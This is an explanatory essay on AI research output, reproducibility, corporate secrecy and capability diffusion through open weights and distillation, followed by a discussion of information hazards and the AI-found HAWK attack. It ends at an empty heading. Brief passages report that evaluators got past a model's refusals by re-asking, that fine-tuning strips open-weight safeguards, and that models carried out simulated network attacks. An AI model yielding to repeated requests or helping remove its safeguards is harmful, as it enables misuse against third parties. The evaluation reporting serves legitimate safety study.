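Invented references are one sign of careless machine writing that others can check. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues looked for them in papers indexed by PubMed, a database of medical research. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives their results:

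| Period | Papers citing at least one paper that doesn't exist |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The rate rose tenfold in about three years, most sharply in mid-2024, but remains below 0.4%. These are medical papers, and most aren't about AI. The rate doesn't measure how many papers are worthless, because a paper with a false reference may still have correct results, and a machine can write a worthless paper with real references.

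Medicine has a related problem with open data. Large health datasets are free to download, so it is easy to search one for correlations and write up whatever appears. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp rise over the past three years in papers that analyse such datasets, many of them with misleading or biologically implausible findings. If one of these papers uses machine learning, a classifier may well count it as an AI paper. Such papers probably account for some of the growth in medical AI papers, though Spick and colleagues weren't measuring AI papers in particular.

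Sound papers may also have become harder to use. Rangarajan and Krishnan scored NeurIPS abstracts on Flesch Reading Ease, a scale on which easier text scores higher, and the average fell from about 24 in 1987 to 13 in 2024. The formula measures only word and sentence length, so a specialist might not notice the difference, and ratings of the same abstracts by six language models showed no decline. Sensational language rose from 1.10 to 1.69 words per hundred between 2015 and 2024, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on abstracts to judge what AI can do.

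### Whether other people can repeat the results

A result that nobody else can repeat adds little to knowledge, however often people cite it. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue that AI researchers publish so fast, and under such weak standards, that policymakers can't tell reliable findings from noise. Much of their evidence comes from other sciences. In psychology, for instance, a project that repeated 100 studies got a significant result in the same direction for only 36% of them, but the evidence from AI is more encouraging.

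Coakley and colleagues used a language model to check 56,800 papers from the five leading conferences for the details that another team would need. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. They then estimated how many results other people could reproduce, using an earlier study by Gundersen and colleagues, who had tried to reproduce a small set of papers by hand. Gundersen and colleagues succeeded with 86% of the papers that shared code and data, and with 33% of those that shared only data. In 2024, 27% of papers shared only data, so the estimate for that year is:

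0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64%

The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. Because the conferences also grew, the estimated number of reproducible papers rose 24-fold, from about 305 to 7,265, while the number of papers overall rose tenfold. Usable knowledge at these conferences may therefore have grown faster than the number of papers.

Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is shaky. The 86% comes from six successes in seven attempts, and the 33% from five in fifteen. With only seven attempts, the true rate for papers with code and data could plausibly be from about 50% to 97%. The calculation also counts papers with private data as not reproducible. Leaving them out would make the rise much less dramatic, from 42% to 70%.

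The language model looked only for a link to code, which doesn't guarantee that the code works. Coakley and colleagues mention a 2016 study in which researchers could run the code for 48.3% of the 601 computer science papers that shared it. In another study, a researcher tried to reproduce 255 papers by rebuilding their methods from scratch and succeeded with 63.4% of them.

Conference checklists don't seem to have caused the improvement. Four of the five conferences introduced checklists in which authors are asked to report such details, and the fifth encourages a statement on reproducibility. Papers were already improving before these changes, and the pace of improvement increased afterwards in only 15 of 35 comparisons, which is no better than chance.

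The five conferences are among the most selective in the field, so reproducibility elsewhere is probably worse. Still, this evidence is the best support for premise 2. Code sharing also matters for the volume argument, because someone who wants to use a new method can now often download the program instead of writing it themselves. In 2024, 69% of experimental papers at these conferences linked to their code, compared with 13% in 2014.

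### What companies leave out

Leading companies, which had previously published some of the field's most important work, became more secretive in the same years that conference papers became more open. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) compared companies by publications, citations, training runs and contributions to algorithms, and found that Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed a large share of the methods that language models depend on.

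Stanford HAI found fully open training code for only four of the 95 notable models of 2025, over 90% of which came from industry. It also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the number of weights, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their largest recent models. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing power a company used, but the estimate doesn't show how the company got such good results from that computing power.

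Citation data also show a retreat, though it's hard to say how large. In Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited publications of each year, the number from industry fell from 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. But the 2024 list includes seven publications with Google authors and five with Microsoft authors, so the six must be papers that companies wrote alone, with joint papers counted separately. Part of the fall could be because companies now publish their best work with universities. The 2024 list may also change as citations accumulate.

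*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact (2025)* examines funding instead of authorship and finds a smaller decline. The share of industry-funded papers has fallen by 14% since 2020, but other researchers have engaged with them more. Companies have evidently kept much of their influence over academic research while publishing a smaller share of it.

Coakley and colleagues found that papers with at least one industry author became less common at the five conferences after a peak between 2018 and 2021. Since 2018, the methods in these papers have been better documented than those in purely academic papers, which is surprising if companies are becoming more secretive. To explain this, they suggest that companies now publish mainly when the code no longer gives them a competitive edge, or when the work is essentially academic research by people who happen to work at a company. If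 so, the papers that companies publish are weak evidence of the quality or openness of their other research.

Selection could also affect what the papers conclude. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research (2025)* describes how a company can review research internally and release the studies that show benefits or successful safety measures, while keeping quiet about harms. A company can do this without falsifying anything. The paper's clearest examples are from tobacco and social media, so it shows that AI companies have the opportunity to select studies this way but is weaker evidence of how often they do.

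Google DeepMind has reportedly slowed its publishing on purpose. In the *Financial Times* article *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*, Heikkilä and Morris (2025) cite current and former researchers who describe stricter internal vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Such an embargo barely affects the number of papers published each year, because the papers still come out. But the field moves quickly, so by the time a competitor reads a paper, Google may already have replaced the method it describes.

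Younger companies may never have published much. A preprint posted on bioRxiv in July 2026 is titled *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups* (unicorns are private companies worth at least a billion dollars). But a company can publish little and still be influential. ETO's company tracker lists only 166 AI research articles by OpenAI between 2015 and 2025, or about 15 a year, so the world's yearly total would barely change if OpenAI stopped publishing. OpenAI ranks 70th among the tracked companies by number of articles but first by average citations, with 1,326 per article, and about half of its articles count as highly cited.

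### Blogs, technical reports and the transparency index

Companies can fairly object to studies that count only formal publications. They now announce much of their research in blog posts, model cards and technical reports, which come out faster than journal articles and may never enter a scholarly database. A startup with no journal articles might have explained its methods in detail on its own website.

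A paper can have great influence while including almost nothing about how to build the system it describes. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, and cited competition and safety as the reasons. OpenAI posted the report on arXiv, so a database would count it like any other paper, and researchers have cited it thousands of times.

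A better test of the companies' reply is what they disclose in any format. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (2025)* does roughly this for 13 companies, using a hundred indicators that cover matters such as training data, risk reduction and how people use the models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups of companies, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15. IBM scored highest. This wide range makes it hard to argue that competition forces every company to be secretive.

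The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates how much companies have changed. Stanford CRFM, which produces the index, says in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that the 2025 edition added new indicators and made several existing ones stricter. It also scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and low scores among the newcomers would reduce the average even if the other companies' scores stayed the same. But newcomers can't explain why individual companies' scores fell. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Stricter indicators may explain some of that drop, but probably not all of it.

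Even without the comparison to 2024, an average of 40 means that blogs and technical reports haven't made up for the missing papers. The companies disclose least about training data, computing power used for training, and what happens after a model's release. Anyone trying to reproduce a leading model would need to know about the data and computing power, so the secrecy that frustrates academic researchers may also slow down people who want to copy the model for harmful purposes.

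## How AI capabilities spread from one group to another

Other developers keep catching up with the leading companies, even though those companies publish little. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Someone who wants a particular capability can usually get it sooner by downloading a model, or by training one on a stronger model's answers, than by reading papers. Premise 3, that published knowledge is a main route by which capability spreads, is true of only a few important ideas.

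### Papers and code

A paper gives its readers a method and some evidence that it works, and the evidence can be as useful as the method. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares the effect to the four-minute mile. After one lab makes a breakthrough, the others know it is possible and put more effort into repeating it. A small academic team with limited public information came close to matching AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

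Readers of AI papers still have to find out which details matter, and that takes computing power. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If published papers contained everything they needed, they could skip most of those experiments. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train its own version, and the rival would be improving its model in the meantime.

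Richer labs read the same papers. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, has published several ways to save computing power, which its American competitors are free to copy. So a paper can help everyone without helping weaker groups catch up.

Code saves the recipient the work of writing and debugging a program, though not the cost of running it. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, give the example of vLLM, a free program for running language models. It lets the same hardware handle two to four times as much work without slowing responses. They also found that Chinese researchers shifted towards cheaper training and smaller models after the United States restricted chip exports in 2022. Papers and code like these probably spread capabilities more than most do, because they help anyone who is short of chips.

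### Open weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets its capabilities and needs only suitable hardware, which they can rent. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study, the UK government's AI Security Institute had models attack a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in the study, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier.

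A full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude. DeepSeek's V4-Pro didn't get as far but cost only $1.19. In a separate set of shorter tests, V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a well-protected real network would be harder to attack.

Researchers usually measure this kind of diffusion by the lag between a capability appearing in a frontier model and in an open-weight model, or in one that runs on consumer hardware. Epoch AI estimates the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months.

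"Not significantly better" is a generous test. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. Under the 5% test, Kimi K2.6 can count as having caught up despite its lower score, because the two scores are so close.

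The difference in scores implies a lag of about seven months, which is similar to the result of the strict test. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer estimates for particular skills, one for cyberattacks and one for understanding pictures of furniture assembly. The table shows them beside the other estimates.

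| Estimate | Published | What it covers | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | General ability, on a single gaming graphics card | 6–12 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, open weights | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, open weights | 4 months (6 on the strict test) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills, open weights | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture, open weights | About 7 months |
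| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills, open weights | 6–7 months |

The lag shows no clear trend. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released in 2025, while Epoch AI found that the general lag had widened slightly. Their tests differ too much to combine the results into one series.

The true lag is probably longer than these figures show. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so an index of public results can't include them.

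Results on a single benchmark can be especially misleading. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of two of the best American models. But the same model was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. Similarly, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought the earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

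Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treats the release as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink, but Epoch AI's October estimate is still within Amodei's range.

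A six-month lag gives defenders little time to prepare for an attack. In another study on Epoch AI's list, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. People could now do this with a downloaded model without understanding how it was trained.

In August 2025, a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models about as good as the best models of six to 12 months earlier. This estimate is more than a year old, but it covers the people with the least money. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models for specific benchmarks, so the lag may be longer in everyday use.

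### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model's developer sends many questions to the stronger model (the teacher), discards the poor answers, and trains the weaker model (the student) to imitate the rest. Ordinary paid access to the teacher is enough, so the developer doesn't need its weights.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too much on this method, called distillation, could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

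DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, which kept some of R1's capability and lost some. The scores are from Epoch AI, and the sizes are the number of weights each model uses at a time.

| Model | Size | Hard competition maths (AIME) | Easier competition maths (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
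| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's ability at easier maths but little of its ability at science. The science questions have four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. A small model can therefore keep a narrow skill quite well, even though broad ability is hard to fit into it. This is a problem if the skill is dangerous, because a criminal may need only one.

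Distillation also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) can be enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The developer of the student model still needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough chips to train it. To match a leading reasoning model, they probably also need to train their own model by trial and error, which takes more computing power and a large supply of practice tasks.

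In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from these models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly spread millions of requests over different accounts and platforms, according to CyberScoop. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. In July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

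People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, calls it "part of the reason" for the rapid progress in Just Security.

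Epoch AI's rough figures suggest that distillation is important but insufficient. The essay assumes that the labs that are behind have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and it guesses that distillation narrows that gap several-fold. If, for illustration, distillation tripled the value of each chip, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold, and something else, perhaps experience, would have to account for the rest. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on Z.ai's model, notes that the GLM series began in March 2021 and considers skill built up over those years the simplest explanation for the company's results.

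This evidence doesn't settle the argument, because a company can have years of experience and still distil heavily, and the number of tokens extracted doesn't show how much a model improved. A proper test would train the same model with and without the American data, and only the Chinese companies could easily do that. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicted that the advantage may fade as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, the lag should grow over the next year or two.

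Distillation fits premise 3 poorly, however much of the spread it accounts for, because the student model learns from a commercial product. A ban on publishing papers wouldn't affect distillation, although such a ban would have made it harder for Reuters to find out what was happening.

### People, chips and theft

A researcher who changes jobs brings knowledge that isn't in any paper, including which promising ideas failed. The new employer still has to supply the computing power. Researchers move both to and from the leading groups, but pay mostly favours moving to them. Epoch AI puts junior pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

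The United States may be becoming less attractive to AI researchers and developers. Stanford HAI found that the number moving there had fallen by 89% since 2017. This could speed or slow the spread of AI capabilities. More skilled people are now working elsewhere, but fewer of them will have learned the methods of a leading American company and be able to take them home.

A group needs chips to train and run models, but it also needs to know how. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so chips are the followers' greatest weakness. They can partly make up for this by renting computing power abroad, smuggling chips or buying weaker ones. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules.

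Having plenty of chips isn't enough either. By Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, xAI used over seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Grok 4 still scored lower on the capability index, at 147.4 compared with 150.0 for GPT-5.

Theft can replace several of the other routes. Stealing a company's weights is like downloading an open model, except that the stolen model may be one of the strongest in the world. Stealing plans or code is more like hiring an employee, because the recipient still has to build something with them. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Theft is probably more common than the public record shows, because successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet.

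### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Capabilities also spread more easily over time, even when nobody shares anything new, because algorithmic progress (better methods) reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a fall of about 2.8-fold a year, usually rounded to threefold. The plausible range is wide, from 5 to 14 months per halving, or a fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

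If the computing power needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold each year and chip prices stay the same, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years and less than $4 million in three. Hundreds of organisations could then afford a capability that only a few companies can afford now.

Individual models fit this reasonably well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it announced in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which scored higher on the index but was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth as many. That is a fall of about 2.8-fold a year over 21 months. One pair of models is weak evidence, and better training data may account for part of the difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a later estimate, based on benchmark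 scores, that is higher than the 2024 one but broadly consistent with it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examined which innovations had produced the 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 that the earlier work implied. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models got, but this explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with computing power. With that switch included, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain at the largest scale.

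If this is right, algorithmic progress has mainly benefited groups with many chips. For small models, a total gain of less than 100-fold over 11 years is at most about 1.5-fold a year, half the usual figure. Distillation and training for reasoning have probably helped small models more since then, so their rate may now be higher.

The transformer came from a single paper, and by this estimate it contributed more to efficiency than all the other innovations of the period combined. Publication was clearly a main way that idea spread. But the hundreds of thousands of other AI papers from those years together seem to have contributed much less to efficiency, which is another problem for the argument based on the number of papers.

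### GPT-3 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI described its GPT-3 language model in a detailed paper in May 2020 but didn't release the weights. Nearly two years later, in May 2022, Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a model of the same size. BLOOM, from an international group of researchers organised by the company Hugging Face, followed in July. Epoch AI estimates that OPT-175B took 39% more computing power to train than GPT-3 and BLOOM took 19% more, so two years of published research hadn't reduced the computing power these two groups used to train a model like GPT-3.

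In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), Ben Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for groups trying to build something like GPT-3 in this period was access to computing power, followed by a shortage of people with the right expertise. BLOOM's developers got their computing power from a French public supercomputer. The GPT-3 paper had given all of these groups the basic recipe at the start, so the lack of a published method can't have been what delayed them.

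OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how the model was trained. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good on some benchmarks, along with its weights and a paper describing the method. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of a speculative estimate for o1.

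Other groups took nearly two years to match the model described in a detailed paper, and about four months to match the one whose maker kept its method secret. This is the opposite of what premise 3 implies, although the cases differ in other ways. DeepSeek could build on V3, a strong model it already had, whereas Meta had to train a huge model from scratch. By 2024, far more people also knew how to do this work, and many of them had presumably learned it from papers.

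DeepSeek may also have had help from OpenAI's own models. According to Just Security, in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed to be connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. When R1 came out, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If he was right, OpenAI's secrecy about its method protected it less than it had hoped, because anyone could still buy the model's answers.

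R1's influence on other developers was probably greater than its practical use. After its release, several Chinese companies that had kept their models closed began releasing weights, and Baidu cited DeepSeek as a reason for doing so. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which must be an exaggeration. But they say that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for.

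DeepSeek improved its models in 2025 without a large increase in computing power. Between V3 in December 2024 and V3.2 a year later, its score on Epoch AI's index rose by 13 points, almost as fast as the frontier, while the estimated computing power for training rose by only 27%. The progress must have come mostly from better methods, better data and distillation, in unknown proportions. DeepSeek used more than twice as much computing power for V4-Pro in April 2026. In AISI's shorter cyber tests, V4-Pro matched a Claude model from five months earlier, but it did worse in the long simulated attacks.

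### India and South Korea

Countries that publish more AI papers don't always build more leading models, though one would expect them to if papers were the main way capabilities spread. China and the United States publish the most papers and build the most leading models, but India and South Korea don't fit this pattern. From 2019 to 2024, authors in India published 3.9 times as many English-language AI articles as authors in South Korea, by ETO's count. Yet Stanford HAI credits South Korea with five notable models in 2025, while India doesn't appear on its chart.

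India's number isn't necessarily zero, because the chart covers only selected countries. Their totals add up to 89 of the 95 notable models worldwide, so a few could be from India. Epoch AI's staff also choose the models on the list, looking for ones that advance the state of the art, attract many citations or have historical significance. They could easily miss a model that is useful mainly in Indian languages.

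South Korea's lead over India depends heavily on one company. LG AI Research had four notable models in 2025, so without it South Korea would probably have had about as many as Britain, which had one. Britain published over 60% more AI articles than South Korea in the earlier period. For every 10,000 articles, the United States had 1.9 notable models, South Korea 1.0, China 0.7 and Britain 0.1. A rich company that trains large models can evidently change a country's position more than tens of thousands of papers can.

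India's papers may be useful in ways the comparison doesn't measure. Many are about medicine, farming or engineering and weren't attempts to build a frontier model. An Indian graduate who learns the field by writing papers and then joins Google adds to the American total. The effect of training so many people might also take a decade to appear in a list of models.

It also measures who builds models, but the spread of capabilities depends on who can use them. Anyone in India or South Korea with enough computing power can run GLM-5.3, even if their country has never produced a notable model.

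## When publishing a finding raises the risk of harm

Premise 4 is that spreading capabilities through research adds more danger than protection. This holds for only some findings, depending largely on whether anyone can fix the weakness a finding reveals and how fast the fix spreads. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, which endangered nobody because nobody was using HAWK yet. In October, news of two flaws in PHP, which about 70% of websites use, leaked early, and people around the world had to rush to update their servers.

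### Information hazards and marginal risk

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition excludes false information, though that can also do harm. An AI paper whose method doesn't work is therefore unlikely to be an information hazard, even if its title is alarming.

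Three of Bostrom's categories apply here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint for a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a skilled developer needs. Sometimes it's enough to learn that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and doesn't know which are worth pursuing, so a paper that singles out the best one can help them even if it contains nothing new.

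Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom lists ways information can do harm but doesn't estimate how common they are, so we can't tell from his list whether premise 4 is true.

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds, given what people could already do without it. A paper that repeats a textbook has a marginal risk close to zero, even if its subject is frightening. But the overall risk can still be high when the marginal risk is low. Once one developer has released a model that can break into computers, a second model with the same ability adds little risk, but the risk from the first release remains.

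The marginal risks of separate papers are also hard to add up. Suppose that a harmful project requires ten pieces of knowledge and that ten papers each supply one. None of the first nine makes the project possible, so a reviewer screening papers one at a time could reasonably pass them all. The tenth does make it possible, but someone could still defend publishing it by pointing out that the other nine pieces were already public.

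Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, suggest that researchers shouldn't use the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice only if other researchers follow it too, since a researcher who holds back alone gives up a publication without preventing any harm.

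### When a finding helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute about GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of its larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then rebuilt the model and released their copy, partly to show that withholding it was futile. Both sides borrowed ideas from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker first and tell the public later.

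Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these ideas would work equally well for AI. They proposed comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, which depends on several things:

| Factor | Favours attackers | Favours defenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing knowledge | Attackers couldn't have discovered the finding themselves | Attackers already know it and defenders don't |
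| Ability to use the finding | The publication supplies almost everything an attack needs | An attack also takes skills or money that attackers lack |
| Effort on a solution | Few people are able or willing to look for one | Many people start looking once they know of the problem |
| Existence of a fix | The weakness is part of how the system works | A small change removes it |
| Spread of the fix | Millions of people must change their equipment or habits | One organisation can update everybody |

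Publishing a finding most helps attackers who are capable enough to use it but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". The zone is different for papers, code and weights because using each takes different skills and resources.

Software flaws usually do well on this test because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Physical systems can be much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Some viruses are even harder to defend against because nobody has managed to make a vaccine. This concern also arose in the dispute over H5N1 influenza research.

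Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble the harder cases, because AI can imitate people and exploit ordinary social habits. They describe criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the phone. The attack worked because people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, and no software update can change that habit. A detector might help, but someone would have to monitor calls and deal with false alarms, and attackers could train their systems to get past it.

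Open weights have a similar problem. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and that its developer can do little to enforce a licence that forbids harmful uses. Even if the developer publishes a safer version, nobody can recall the old copies.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. This gives premise 4 limited support, because a significant fraction needn't be a majority, and their examples are all technologies with an obvious harmful use, unlike most AI research. They also left out benefits unrelated to security, such as better medicine. Since 2020, AI has become good at finding flaws in software, so more of the worrying uses now involve weaknesses that programmers can fix.

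### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets a browser check that a website is genuine. A powerful quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers to propose more replacements. HAWK was one of nine proposals that reached the third round of NIST's evaluation. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster way to attack HAWK.

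HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with very many dimensions. Its designers disguised a highly structured lattice, so an attacker has to work out how the disguised version matches the original. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could reduce the problem to one at most half the size. It remained unknown whether an attacker could find such a symmetry.

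Mythos found a way to do it. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) describes the attack, which uses a method by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's own designers, to extract the symmetry, and then van Gent and Pulles's method to recover the secret key. For HAWK-512, this lowers the estimated work by a factor of about four trillion, from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far more than any computer could perform. The researchers recovered a key only from HAWK-256, a small version meant for practice, in a few hours on one server.

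HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling the size of its keys, but its main attraction was compactness. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), a secure version would no longer have been efficient enough to compete. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* marks it as withdrawn, which leaves eight candidates.

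The withdrawal came about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells cryptography assessments, but Anthropic had already sent the attack to the designers in June. An outside cryptographer confirmed the result within five hours of the announcement. Checking it was easy because the attack came with code that recovered a key. By contrast, two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in another of the model's results, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher.

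Nearly everything on Shevlane and Dafoe's list favoured publication here. There were no users to attack, and the remedy was to stop considering HAWK. Secrecy probably wouldn't have kept the attack from others for long either. Qtonic Quantum describes a weaker attack by a separate team using GPT-5.6, in a draft dated 17 July. Leiden University notes that a human researcher reached results similar to the model's later that week. If everyone had kept quiet, NIST might have made HAWK a standard without knowing about the weakness.

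An attack on a signature scheme that people already rely on would be much harder to handle. Attackers could use it at once, while companies would have to find and replace the scheme in every product that contained it. Anthropic raises this possibility and leaves open what researchers should do. The question may become urgent, because finding the HAWK attack took only 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and the researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography.

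### The PHP flaws

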